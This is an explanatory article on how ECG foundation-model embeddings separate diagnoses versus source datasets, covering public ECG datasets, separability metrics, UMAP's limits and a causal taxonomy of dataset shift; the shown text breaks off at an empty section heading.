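# Dataset shift and the separation of diagnoses in ECG model representations

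## ECG recordings, the main datasets and learned representations

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to find abnormal rhythms and damaged heart muscle, and since the late 2010s researchers have also trained neural networks to read it. Many newer models work in two stages. A large network, the encoder, turns each recording into a list of numbers, the embedding, and a small classifier turns the embedding into a diagnosis. This works only if recordings with the same diagnosis get similar embeddings. But recordings from the same hospital or dataset often get similar embeddings too, whatever the diagnosis, and sometimes the source of a recording affects its embedding more than the diagnosis does.

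In an extreme example, *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (Filice, De Rose et al., 2026) tested the encoder ECG-JEPA on public recordings from Brazil, the United States and China, some of them from patients with atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. For each recording, the researchers found the ten others with the closest embeddings. These neighbours came from the same dataset practically every time, an agreement of 1.00. Agreement on diagnosis was 0.57, where guessing would give about 0.5 if half the recordings showed the disorder. A Brazilian recording with atrial fibrillation therefore sat among other Brazilian recordings, with and without it. Filice and colleagues call this high dataset-level separability and low label-level separability. Another encoder, ECGFounder, scored 0.88 on diagnosis, but its 0.72 on dataset is still about twice what chance would give with three equally large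 datasets.

Some of the difference between ECG datasets is already present in the signals before an encoder processes them. In *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues found that recordings clustered by source (the hospital, cohort or programme they come from) even without a learned encoder. They took 150 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 150 with normal rhythm from each of three public datasets, matched for age and sex. They divided each recording by its largest absolute value to remove differences in scale, and described the signals with hand-built features. On the resulting map, areas for atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm were still recognisable to some extent, but each source also had its own region.

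### What a 12-lead ECG records

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes, one on each limb and six across the chest, from which the machine computes twelve voltage traces, or leads. Each lead measures a different direction through the heart: I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF from the limbs, and V1 to V6 from the chest. A ten-second recording at 500 samples per second has 5,000 values per lead and 60,000 in total. Not all of these are independent, because lead II equals the sum of leads I and III, and aVR, aVL and aVF add up to zero. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients*, used both identities to screen out recordings with electrode faults.

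A normal heartbeat begins with the P wave, as the electrical impulse spreads over the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, follows when the impulse reaches the ventricles, the larger chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and measures how long the impulse takes to get from the atria into the ventricles. The ST segment runs from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave. It normally stays close to the baseline, and if it is raised or lowered, that can be a sign that heart muscle is short of blood.

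Doctors call the normal pattern sinus rhythm, after the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker. In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of contracting, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes arrive at irregular intervals. The disorder raises the risk of stroke. Conduction disturbances are delays and blocks along the impulse's path. A bundle branch block, for example, is a block in one of the two main branches into the ventricles, and it widens the QRS complex. First-degree atrioventricular block is a mild conduction disturbance in which every impulse reaches the ventricles, but slowly, so the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds.

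Atrial fibrillation changes the whole ECG strip, while first-degree block can lengthen the PR interval by only a few tens of milliseconds. Differences between data sources are no smaller when the diagnosis is subtle. Plagwitz and colleagues could still tell atrial fibrillation from sinus rhythm across their datasets, but they warn that source differences could completely hide a diagnosis with a smaller effect on the signal.

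The label "conduction disturbance" also covers different diagnoses in different datasets. Filice and colleagues use it for ten conditions in PTB-XL, a German dataset, but only three in CODE-15%, a Brazilian one, and consider the variation acceptable. However, left anterior fascicular block, the most frequent conduction diagnosis in PTB-XL, has no label in CODE-15%, so comparing "conduction disturbance" between the two datasets partly means comparing different diseases.

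### From signal to prediction

Software first converts an ECG, such as a ten-second recording of a patient in atrial fibrillation, into the form the encoder expects, which may mean resampling, filtering or rescaling it. Each model has its own procedure for this step, and Filice and colleagues followed each one.

The encoder then processes the signal in short stretches, or tokens, and outputs a row of numbers for each. With *p* tokens and *q* numbers per token, the output is a *p* × *q* table. To get one embedding per recording, Filice and colleagues reduced the table to a single row of *q* numbers, either by keeping only the last token or by taking the largest value in each column. Few of the *q* numbers mean anything by themselves. The important properties are which recordings have embeddings close together and whether some direction in the embedding space separates sick patients from healthy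 ones.

Researchers can look for such a direction with a probe, a small classifier trained on embeddings to test what information they contain. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and converts the sum to a probability: *P*(atrial fibrillation) = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*), where *z* is the embedding, *w* and *b* are the learned weights and offset, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the probability passes a chosen threshold, the probe predicts atrial fibrillation. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the hospital instead of a diagnosis.

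The encoder's weights come from pretraining, an earlier and much longer round of training on a large collection of ECGs, often without diagnoses. In masked pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the signal. ECG-JEPA belongs to this family, but it predicts the embedding of the hidden part instead of the raw voltages. In contrastive pretraining, the network learns to give similar embeddings to related pieces, such as neighbouring segments of one recording, and dissimilar embeddings to unrelated ones. Other encoders learn from doctors' text reports, and ECGFounder learned directly from diagnostic labels. An ECG foundation model is an encoder pretrained on many recordings and intended for reuse across many tasks.

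Users can fine-tune the encoder, adapting its weights to a new task, or freeze it, leaving the weights unchanged. Freezing makes comparisons cleaner because the embeddings then depend only on the pretraining and preprocessing. Results still depend on the probe, the classifier trained on the embeddings. Filice and colleagues describe their method as linear probing, but of the five classifiers they trained, only logistic regression is linear. The others, including random forests and a small neural network, can capture nonlinear patterns, and the published scores come from the best classifier in each setting.

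A good probe score shows that an embedding contains the information, but not that pretraining put it there. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained linear probes on five pretrained encoders and on one with random weights, and the random one matched the best pretrained encoders on many tasks. Evidently, much of the information in a signal survives an untrained network. The same should hold for traces of the hospital or the machine, so an embedding can reveal a recording's origin even if pretraining did not make that information easier to detect.

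### Performance measures

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with a condition whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it does not depend on the classification threshold.

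F1 depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 100 patients with atrial fibrillation and 100 without, it flags 90 correctly and 5 wrongly, for an F1 of 0.92. Among 100 patients with the condition and 9,900 without, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, and F1 falls to 0.26. Filice and colleagues balanced their classes, so the F1 of 0.97 that ECGFounder reached for atrial fibrillation on CODE-15% does not predict its F1 in a clinic where few patients have the condition. AUROC, by contrast, can stay high when a condition is rare and most positive predictions are wrong, so Berger and colleagues want precision and recall reported with it for each diagnosis. Small numbers are also a problem, since 13 diagnostic labels in the standard PTB-XL test set have fewer than ten positive examples.

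Cross-validation splits a dataset into folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been the test set. The folds must not share patients. If all the data come from one hospital, a classifier that relies on features specific to that hospital does equally well in every fold and fails only on data from elsewhere. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) documents how misleading the results can be and how data from several sources can mitigate the problem.

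### The public datasets

Hospitals hold large numbers of ECGs but rarely share them, so researchers rely on a few open datasets. Berger and colleagues surveyed 28 papers on ECG representation learning and found that 23 reported results on PTB-XL.

| Dataset | Country | Years | Recordings | Sampling rate | Device | Who assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Germany | 1989–1996 | 21,799 from 18,869 patients | 500 Hz, upsampled from 400 Hz | Schiller | Cardiologists wrote 67% of the initial reports and ECG machines 31%; a second cardiologist checked many |
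| CODE-15% | Brazil | 2010–2016 | 345,779 from 233,770 patients | 400 Hz | TEB and Micromed | Cardiologists' reports combined with automatic analysis; medical students reviewed unresolved conflicts |
| Georgia | United States | Not given | 10,344 public | 500 Hz | Not given | Not given for this dataset |
| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo | China | Not given | 45,152, one per patient | 500 Hz | GE MUSE system | Two physicians, with a senior physician to settle disagreements |
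| MIMIC-IV-ECG | United States | 2008–2019 | About 800,000 from about 160,000 patients | 500 Hz | Burdick/Spacelabs, Philips, GE | ECG machines; cardiologists' reports exist for about 600,000, but their text is not in the release |

Any two rows differ in several columns. When an encoder separates Brazilian recordings from German ones, the cause could be the machine, the decade, the patients or how the files were prepared, and the comparison alone does not show which.

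The entries for PTB-XL come from two documents by Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, both titled *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. The original paper (2020) gives the origin of the reports, the machines' 400 Hz sampling rate and a total of 21,837 recordings, a figure that Filice and colleagues and Berger and colleagues repeat. The current release (2022) has 38 fewer recordings because the maintainers removed duplicates. It also includes ready-made folds that keep all of a patient's recordings together.

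The benchmark by Filice and colleagues that found the ECG-JEPA result lists PTB-XL as having no atrial fibrillation, so the comparison leaves out these German recordings. However, the 2020 PTB-XL paper counts 1,514 recordings with the disorder. A likely explanation is that PTB-XL files atrial fibrillation under rhythm statements rather than diagnostic ones, so a search of the diagnostic categories misses it.

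CODE-15% comes from a public telehealth network in the state of Minas Gerais. Ribeiro, Lima, Paixão and colleagues (2021) explain in *CODE-15%* that some recordings last ten seconds and others seven, and that they padded them all with zeros to 4,096 samples. A seven-second recording has 648 zeros at each end. Unless preprocessing removes this padding, an encoder can recognise such a recording from the zeros alone. Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025) have since described a successor, CODE-II, with 2.7 million recordings from the same network and 66 diagnostic classes. Its open part covers 15,000 patients.

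Less is known about the Georgia dataset than about the others. Researchers at Emory University in Atlanta assembled it for a public competition. *Classification of 12-lead ECGs*, by Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues, describes label quality only for the competition's data as a whole. Some of those labels came from machines, some from one cardiologist and some from a consensus of several cardiologists.

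In *A large scale 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia study*, Zheng, Guo and Chu (2022) name the GE system that stored the Chinese collection's recordings, and Plagwitz and colleagues report that the recording devices were also GE's. The collection combines two cohorts, and 34,905 of its 45,152 recordings are from Ningbo. The remaining 10,247 are exactly the number that Filice and colleagues give for "Chapman-Shaoxing+Ningbo", so their Chinese data seem to contain no recordings from Ningbo.

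*MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains recordings from a single Boston medical centre. Unusually for a single source, it includes machines from several manufacturers, and it gives a code for the individual machine behind each recording. A separate release, *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD* (Strodthoff, Lopez Alcaraz and Haverkamp, 2024), provides diagnoses.

According to Berger and colleagues, researchers commonly use MIMIC-IV-ECG and CODE-15% for pretraining, and PTB-XL and the Chinese data for testing. The division is not strict. Filice and colleagues acknowledge that some of their encoders had been pretrained on parts of the test datasets, and they knew of no open dataset that was new to all of them.

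## Measuring whether recordings group by diagnosis or by dataset

Embeddings can group recordings by diagnosis and by dataset at the same time, so Filice and colleagues score the two properties separately in their January 2026 benchmark. Label-level separability is how well the embedding space distinguishes clinical classes, such as atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm. Dataset-level separability is the structure that comes from differences in acquisition protocols, patient populations, preprocessing or pretraining. Filice and colleagues want the first to be high and the second low.

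Each score uses the same formula whether recordings are grouped by diagnosis or by dataset. The dataset scores therefore cannot distinguish between the causes in the definition.

Biologists have a similar problem when they combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* compared 16 methods for combining such data, using 14 metrics. Some metrics measured how well a method removed differences between laboratories, and others measured how well it preserved biological differences between cells.

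Suppose an ECG encoder outputs only two numbers per recording, so each recording is a point on a plane. The horizontal position depends on the diagnosis, with atrial fibrillation centered at +3 and normal rhythm at −3. The vertical position depends on the dataset, with dataset A centered at +3 and dataset B at −3. The standard deviation around each center is 1 in both directions. With 100 recordings of each combination of diagnosis and dataset, the points form four round clusters at the corners of a square. A vertical line through the middle separates the diagnoses, and a horizontal line separates the datasets equally well.

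### Agreement among nearest neighbours

To compute neighbour agreement, take one recording, find the *k* recordings with the closest embeddings, and count how many belong to the same group. Then average over all *n* recordings. Filice and colleagues use *k* = 10 and describe the measure only in words, but its usual formula is

agreement = (1 / *nk*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ **1**(*g*ⱼ = *g*ᵢ)

where *g*ᵢ is the group of recording *i*, *j* runs over its *k* nearest neighbours, and **1**(·) equals 1 if the groups match and 0 if they do not. If *g* stands for the diagnosis, the result is a label-level score. If it stands for the dataset, the result is a dataset-level score. A Brazilian recording with atrial fibrillation that has seven neighbours with the disorder and nine from Brazil contributes 0.7 to one average and 0.9 to the other. In the four-cloud example nearly all neighbours come from the same cloud,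 so both scores are practically 1.

Neighbour agreement depends only on each recording's immediate surroundings. A diagnosis split into ten tight clusters across the embedding space scores as well as one that forms a single compact group. The score also does not reflect whether atrial fibrillation lies on the same side of normal rhythm in every dataset. Repeat recordings of the same person, which are common in CODE-15%, inflate the score because they are likely to be neighbours and to come from the same dataset, and they often share a diagnosis.

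*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) combines the two counts into one number for microscope images of tumours. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours and divides the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only one of ten encoders scored above 1, at 1.2. The ratio works for these data because the five cancer types and five centres occur in matching proportions, so a random neighbour shares the type as often as the centre. In a benchmark with two equally common diagnoses and four datasets of equal size, an embedding with no information would score 2.

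A newer version of this index counts only the neighbours that favour one grouping over the other. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula as

index = Σ*S* / Σ(*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of neighbours with the same class from a different centre, and *O* is the number with a different class from the same centre. The count leaves out images from the same physical unit as the starting image, which for ECGs would mean leaving out the same patient's other recordings. The index runs from 0 to 1, but it breaks down in the four-cloud example. Nearly every neighbour there shares both the diagnosis and the dataset, so *S* and *O* are both close to zero and the result depends on a few stray points. The choice of *k* is a problem too. The best value differs between encoders, so the study used the median of their best values for all of them,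 and it acknowledges that no single *k* both suits each model and allows a direct comparison.

### Distance between group centres

Centroid separation compares the distance between two groups' centres with how widely the groups spread:

separation = ‖*m*₁ − *m*₂‖ / *s*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average embeddings of the two groups, and *s* is a measure of spread within them. Filice and colleagues describe their measure as a normalised distance between centroids but do not give its formula. They also do not say how they combine the distances for the six pairs of their four datasets.

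The choice of *s* can change the result greatly. In the four-cloud example, the centres of the two diagnoses are 6 apart. If *s* is the spread along the line between the centres, it equals 1 and the separation is 6. If *s* is the typical distance of a recording from its group's centre in any direction, it is about 3.3, because each diagnosis consists of two clouds, one per dataset. The separation is then only 1.8. Under this second choice, moving the datasets farther apart lowers the label-level score even though nothing about the diagnoses has changed. For example, moving them from ±3 to ±10 on the vertical axis would lower the score to about 0.6.

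A group's centre also gives little information about its shape. If a group has two clumps, its centre can lie in the empty space between them, and the ten conduction disturbances in PTB-XL could easily form several clumps. The score also has no upper limit, so a separation of 6 has no direct equivalent on the scale of neighbour agreement.

### Clusters and the adjusted Rand index

Another approach is to look for clusters without using any labels and then check what the clusters correspond to. Filice and colleagues use a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the embeddings as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds and assigns each recording to the cloud it most probably came from. The Rand index then compares these clusters with the diagnoses or the datasets, one pair of recordings at a time. If *a* is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings and *b* the number that are apart in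 both, then

RI = (*a* + *b*) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

Unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

According to the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, its *adjusted_rand_score* function returns a score close to 0 for random groupings and exactly 1 for identical ones, and the score is never below −0.5.

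In the four-cloud example, which has 400 recordings, a model with two clusters has to merge the clouds two by two. If it merges them by dataset, the ARI is 1 for the dataset and practically 0 for the diagnosis, even though a straight line separates the diagnoses almost perfectly. The plain Rand index for the diagnosis is 0.50 over the 79,800 pairs of recordings. Merging the clouds by diagnosis fits the data equally well and reverses the two ARIs, so the result depends on the algorithm's random starting point. With four clusters, the model finds all four clouds, and both ARIs are about 0.5.

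The number of clusters therefore affects ARI as much as the embedding does, but Filice and colleagues do not state how many they used. With few clusters, ARI is high for the more prominent grouping and can be near zero for the other. ECG-JEPA's ARI was 0.00 for atrial fibrillation and 1.00 for the dataset, but this alone does not prove that its embeddings lack information about the disorder. Its low neighbour agreement on the diagnosis is better evidence of a weakness.

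### A probe that predicts the dataset

To predict the dataset instead of the diagnosis, researchers train a logistic regression on frozen embeddings, with one set of weights per dataset and no patient in both the training and the test part. For an embedding *z*, the probability of dataset *d* is

*P*(*d* | *z*) = exp(*w*_d · *z* + *b*_d) / Σₑ exp(*w*ₑ · *z* + *b*ₑ)

where the sum runs over all the datasets. The probe chooses the most probable dataset, and its accuracy is the share of test recordings for which the choice is correct. Filice and colleagues did not include such a probe in their benchmark.

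A probe can detect much weaker dataset differences than neighbour agreement can. Distances between embeddings depend on all their dimensions, whereas a probe can give a large weight to one informative direction and ignore the rest. In the tumour images, de Jong and colleagues used logistic regression to identify the medical centre with up to 99.3% accuracy, and a classifier based on the three nearest neighbours was less accurate. High probe accuracy shows that the embedding contains information about the dataset, but doesn't show that this information dominates it.

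This sensitivity makes the probe poor at ranking encoders. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested five encoders for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. A probe trained to distinguish 88 recordings in one collection from 1,187 in a Korean one had an AUROC of 1.000 for every encoder. With randomly shuffled dataset labels, the average AUROC fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, so the probe was not just memorising its training data. With the true labels and 88 recordings from each collection, the AUROC stayed at 1.000, so the unequal sizes did not explain the result either. The embeddings of all five encoders differ between the two collections, but the probe cannot identify the worst encoder because all five scored 1.000.

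Probe accuracy also depends on how powerful the probe is, and a diagnostic classifier may ignore information that a probe can find. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) found in *PhysioTRACE* that the relation between how easily a probe identifies the source and how well a model performs on new sources changes sign from one dataset to another.

### Correcting for chance

Neighbours sometimes belong to the same group by chance. The chance level of neighbour agreement is the sum of the squared group shares, since a recording from a group with share *p* has a random neighbour from the same group with probability *p*. This gives 0.5 for two equally common diagnoses and 0.25 for four equally large datasets. The level can be much higher when groups are unequal in size, and would be 0.87 for Zare's two collections.

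A simple correction puts such scores on a common scale:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. ARI and Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, already have this form. For probes, scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* can make the same adjustment. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each group, so its chance level is 0.5 for two datasets and 0.25 for four, whatever their sizes. A probe that always chose the Korean collection in Zare's test would be right 93% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5 and its corrected score 0.

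Label-level and dataset-level scores are not comparable without the correction. An agreement of 0.6 is weak for two diagnoses, where the corrected score is 0.2, but considerable for four datasets, where it is 0.47. The correction can even change whether the diagnosis or the dataset scores higher. For conduction disturbances, ECGFounder had an agreement of 0.79 on the diagnosis and 0.71 on the dataset. If the two classes were of equal size, and the four datasets were too, the corrected scores would be 0.58 and 0.61, putting the dataset slightly ahead.

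The corrected scale fixes the two end points, but a score of 0.6 over two groups is still not equivalent to 0.6 over four groups. It also doesn't help with centroid separation, which has no maximum.

### What a UMAP picture can show

Filice and colleagues also publish a UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) map of each embedding space. UMAP plots the recordings in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours in the full embedding close together where possible. Such maps are popular because they make separate groups easy to see, but groups that look separate on the map may not be separate in the full embedding.

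A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between thousands of points that have hundreds of coordinates. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) calculated that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. They also compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on a map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets, where 1 means no overlap, was consistently above 0.7.

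Chari and Pachter's most relevant tests for ECGs concern whether two sets of data mix. Cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus mixed well in one version of the original data but looked more separate on the map. In another version, which differed only in scaling, separate populations looked well mixed on the map. Chari and Pachter also merged two pancreas datasets with two methods. The datasets mixed to a similar extent either way, but one UMAP showed them mixed and the other showed them apart. A researcher who judged an ECG encoder by whether datasets overlap on a map could likewise mistake mixed datasets for separate ones, or separate ones for mixed.

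Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend the maps in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They showed that fewer than 40% of a cell's neighbours on a map were its neighbours in the original data, but that the neighbours on the map still predicted the right cell type for over 90% of cells. So UMAP preserves classes and rough neighbourhoods, at least in their data. They replied only to Chari and Pachter's claim that such maps are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant, and did not discuss the mixing tests. They also agree that researchers should check anything they notice on a map in the original data.

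*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters among the known faults of UMAP and of t-SNE, an older method of the same kind. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE does this, but the proof does not automatically extend to UMAP. The paper also cites theoretical evidence that any method that draws data in a fixed, small number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

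Filice and colleagues use their maps cautiously. They tried several UMAP settings, call the maps qualitative, and computed their scores before UMAP reduced the data to two dimensions. However, the maps are based on only the 50 numbers in each embedding that most influenced a diagnostic classifier, and the scores probably are too. Selecting numbers this way favours label-level separability, so dataset-level separability in the complete embedding may well be higher than the published scores.

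### Moving one dataset

The four-cloud example also shows when dataset-level separability is harmless. Suppose researchers train a logistic regression on dataset A to detect atrial fibrillation. Only the horizontal position carries information about the diagnosis, so the classifier is in effect a threshold at 0 on that axis. It flags 99.9% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation in dataset A and the same share in dataset B, because the vertical difference between the datasets doesn't affect it. Label-level and dataset-level separability are both nearly perfect in this example.

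Now suppose that different recording equipment moves every embedding in B by −4 along the diagnosis axis. Atrial fibrillation in B is then centred at −1 and normal rhythm at −7. At the old threshold, the sensitivity in B is Φ(−1), or about 16%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The classifier still correctly identifies almost everyone without the disorder.

AUROC within B does not change, because both groups moved together. The probability that a random recording with atrial fibrillation lies to the right of a random normal one is still Φ(6/√2), or more than 0.9999. The two groups are still as well separated as before, so a new threshold at −4 would restore sensitivity to 99.9%. A study that reported only the AUROC within each dataset would not reveal the drop in sensitivity.

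If B moved by the same amount along the dataset axis instead, the datasets would end up further apart, but the classifier would work as before:

| Position of dataset B | Neighbour agreement on diagnosis and on dataset | Distance between the datasets' centres | Sensitivity in B at the old threshold | AUROC within B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | About 1 for both | 6.0 | 99.9% | About 1 |
| Moved by −4 along the diagnosis axis | About 1 for both | 7.2 | 16% | About 1 |
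| Moved by −4 along the dataset axis | About 1 for both | 10.0 | 99.9% | About 1 |

An embedding can therefore separate both diagnoses and datasets, so a high dataset score does not imply a poor diagnostic classifier. The direction of a shift matters more than its size. A linear classifier computes *w* · *z* + *b*, so if every embedding in a dataset moves by δ, every score changes by *w* · δ. A shift at right angles to *w* changes no scores, however large it is, while a much smaller shift along *w* can ruin the classifier's accuracy. Size still matters in practice because a trained classifier usually gives some weight to directions that separate datasets. If the weight on the dataset axis were 5% of the weight on the diagnosis axis, a shift of 80 along the dataset axis would change every score by as much as a shift of 4 along the diagnosis axis.

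Neighbour agreement would detect the problem if the neighbours of each recording in B were chosen only from A. Before the shift, these neighbours nearly always share the recording's diagnosis. After the shift of −4 along the diagnosis axis, about 16% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation in B have mostly matching neighbours in A, while normal recordings still match. The average is 58%, barely above the chance level of 50%.

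Evidence from real images also suggests that a distinct dataset is not always the one on which a model does worst. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) studied six collections of heart ultrasound images and models that outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They used differences between the collections to predict, with moderate accuracy, how much performance a model trained on one would lose on another. They concluded that separability and performance on a new dataset are "related but not equivalent".

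## Kinds of dataset shift and what each does to a representation

In the example with four clouds, different recording equipment moved one dataset's embeddings and cut a classifier's sensitivity from 99.9% to 16%. Datasets can also differ because their patients are older, because a disease is more common at one hospital, or because doctors apply different criteria. The general term for all of these is dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as any difference between the joint distributions of the training data and the test data:

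*P*_train(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*_test(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the input, such as an ECG, and *y* is the class, such as atrial fibrillation or normal rhythm. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the two. It splits into factors in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*y* | *x*) *P*(*x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*) *P*(*y*)

Dataset shifts are usually named according to what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs *P*(*x*) change, but the probability of a diagnosis for a given input, *P*(*y* | *x*), stays the same. In prior probability shift, the diagnoses become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each diagnosis stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between input and diagnosis changes. Researchers have used these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift that requires *P*(*y* | *x*) to stay the same and another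 that requires it to change.

### The causal order behind an ECG

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, proposed names that refer to the cause of a shift. They added a variable for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and treated the medical image as an imperfect measurement of it. For an ECG, the corresponding variable is the heart's electrical activity, *h*. If *a* stands for patient characteristics such as age and sex, *d* for the disease, *x* for the recorded signal and *y* for the label in the dataset, the order of events gives

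*P*(*a*) · *P*(*d* | *a*) · *P*(*h* | *d*, *a*) · *P*(*x* | *h*) · *P*(*y* | *x*)

Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors:

- population shift changes *P*(*a*), the mix of patients
- prevalence shift changes *P*(*d* | *a*), how common the disease is among similar patients
- manifestation shift changes *P*(*h* | *d*, *a*), how the disease affects the heart's activity
- acquisition shift changes *P*(*x* | *h*), how equipment and software turn that activity into a signal
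- annotation shift changes *P*(*y* | *x*), how people or machines label the signal

The last factor assumes that the label comes from reading the ECG. Castro and colleagues suggest testing this by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the recording first. Editing would change a cardiologist's reading of the trace but not a diagnosis from an ultrasound scan. The ultrasound diagnosis depends on the disease, not the signal, so the factor becomes *P*(*y* | *d*).

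The order separates influences on the heart from influences on the recording alone. Age, disease and medication change *h*, which changes the signal. Electrodes, filters and file formats change only *x*. The circumstances of a recording can belong to either group. *ADAPTOOD* (Vavaroutas, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists rest, exercise and surgery among the conditions that cause shifts between ECG datasets. Exercise speeds up the heart, so it changes *h* even if the machine and its settings stay the same.

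### Acquisition shift

In an acquisition shift, the same heart produces a different signal. Suppose hospital B's machine records every voltage 10% too low. Doctors diagnose left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, partly from tall QRS complexes, and a common criterion sets the limit at 3.5 millivolts for the sum of two voltages. A patient whose sum is 3.7 millivolts at hospital A would have a sum of 3.3 at B, below the limit. The encoder computes the embedding from the signal, so B's embeddings can move too, for sick and healthy patients alike. File preparation also changes the signal, as with the zeros added to both ends of the seven-second recordings in CODE-15%.

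*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional example to show why the cause of a shift matters. A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works at one hospital and fails at another. Investigators notice that the input data differ and try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble those at the new hospital. This hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the measurements need to be calibrated. Weighting would fail in the voltage example for the same reason. It would favour patients at A whose QRS complexes really are smaller, and their diagnoses are a poor guide to those of patients at B whose complexes only look smaller.

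### Population, prevalence and manifestation shift

Population shift occurs when, for example, one dataset comes from young adults and another from elderly patients. If nothing else differs, 70-year-olds with a given heart rhythm have the same distribution of embeddings in both datasets, and only their number changes. The datasets occupy the same regions of the embedding space in different proportions. According to Castro and colleagues, a predictor learned from one dataset is equally valid for the other, as long as the training data cover the new patients. A model that is too simple can still predict poorly, and importance weighting is a common remedy.

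Overall performance can change even when performance on each kind of patient does not. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of atrial fibrillation cases in patients under 60 and 80% in older patients. Its overall sensitivity is 87.5% at a hospital where half of the cases are in older patients, and 81.5% at one where 90% are.

Prevalence shift changes the proportion of patients who have the disease, but not the signals of sick or healthy patients. A cardiology ward records more atrial fibrillation than a general practice. In the embedding space, the clouds for the two diagnoses stay in place, but the number of points in each changes. Researchers can also create this shift by balancing classes, which Castro and colleagues list among its causes. A training set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients differs in prevalence from almost any clinic. Population shift often causes prevalence shift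 too, because atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age.

Manifestation shift means that the same disease looks different in different places. Patients with atrial fibrillation in intensive care may have very fast heartbeats, while outpatients with the same disorder may take drugs that slow the heart. Their ECGs differ even when recorded on the same machine. Classifications of shift based only on *x* and *y* cannot separate this from acquisition shift, because both change *P*(*x* | *y*). Castro and colleagues' extra variable separates them in theory, but applying the distinction requires data on the patients or the machines.

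### Annotation shift

Annotation shift changes which recordings count as positive without changing their embeddings, because a frozen encoder receives the signal without the label. Suppose doctors at hospital A report first-degree atrioventricular block when the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds, and doctors at hospital B only when it exceeds 220. A recording with an interval of 210 milliseconds is positive at A and negative at B, but its embedding is the same. Combining the two datasets can therefore lower label-level separability.

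If a classifier learned A's criterion, it would flag the 210-millisecond recording at B, where it would count as a false positive. Its measured specificity would fall even though its output for each signal had not changed. Re-annotation, which Castro and colleagues describe as tedious and time-consuming, may be the only remedy.

Labels in public ECG data can differ greatly from expert readings. *Analysis of an adaptive lead weighted ResNet for multiclass classification* (2022) describes a model that came second of 41 in an international ECG competition. Two clinicians independently reread 100 recordings that the model had misclassified for left axis deviation, an unusual direction of the heart's electrical current. They agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.92), but their agreement with the training labels was slightly worse than chance (kappas −0.06 and −0.16). The sample exaggerates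 the problem because it contains only recordings where the model and the label disagreed. Still, the clinicians' agreement with each other suggests that many of those labels were wrong or followed some other criterion.

### Guessing the hospital from the diagnosis alone

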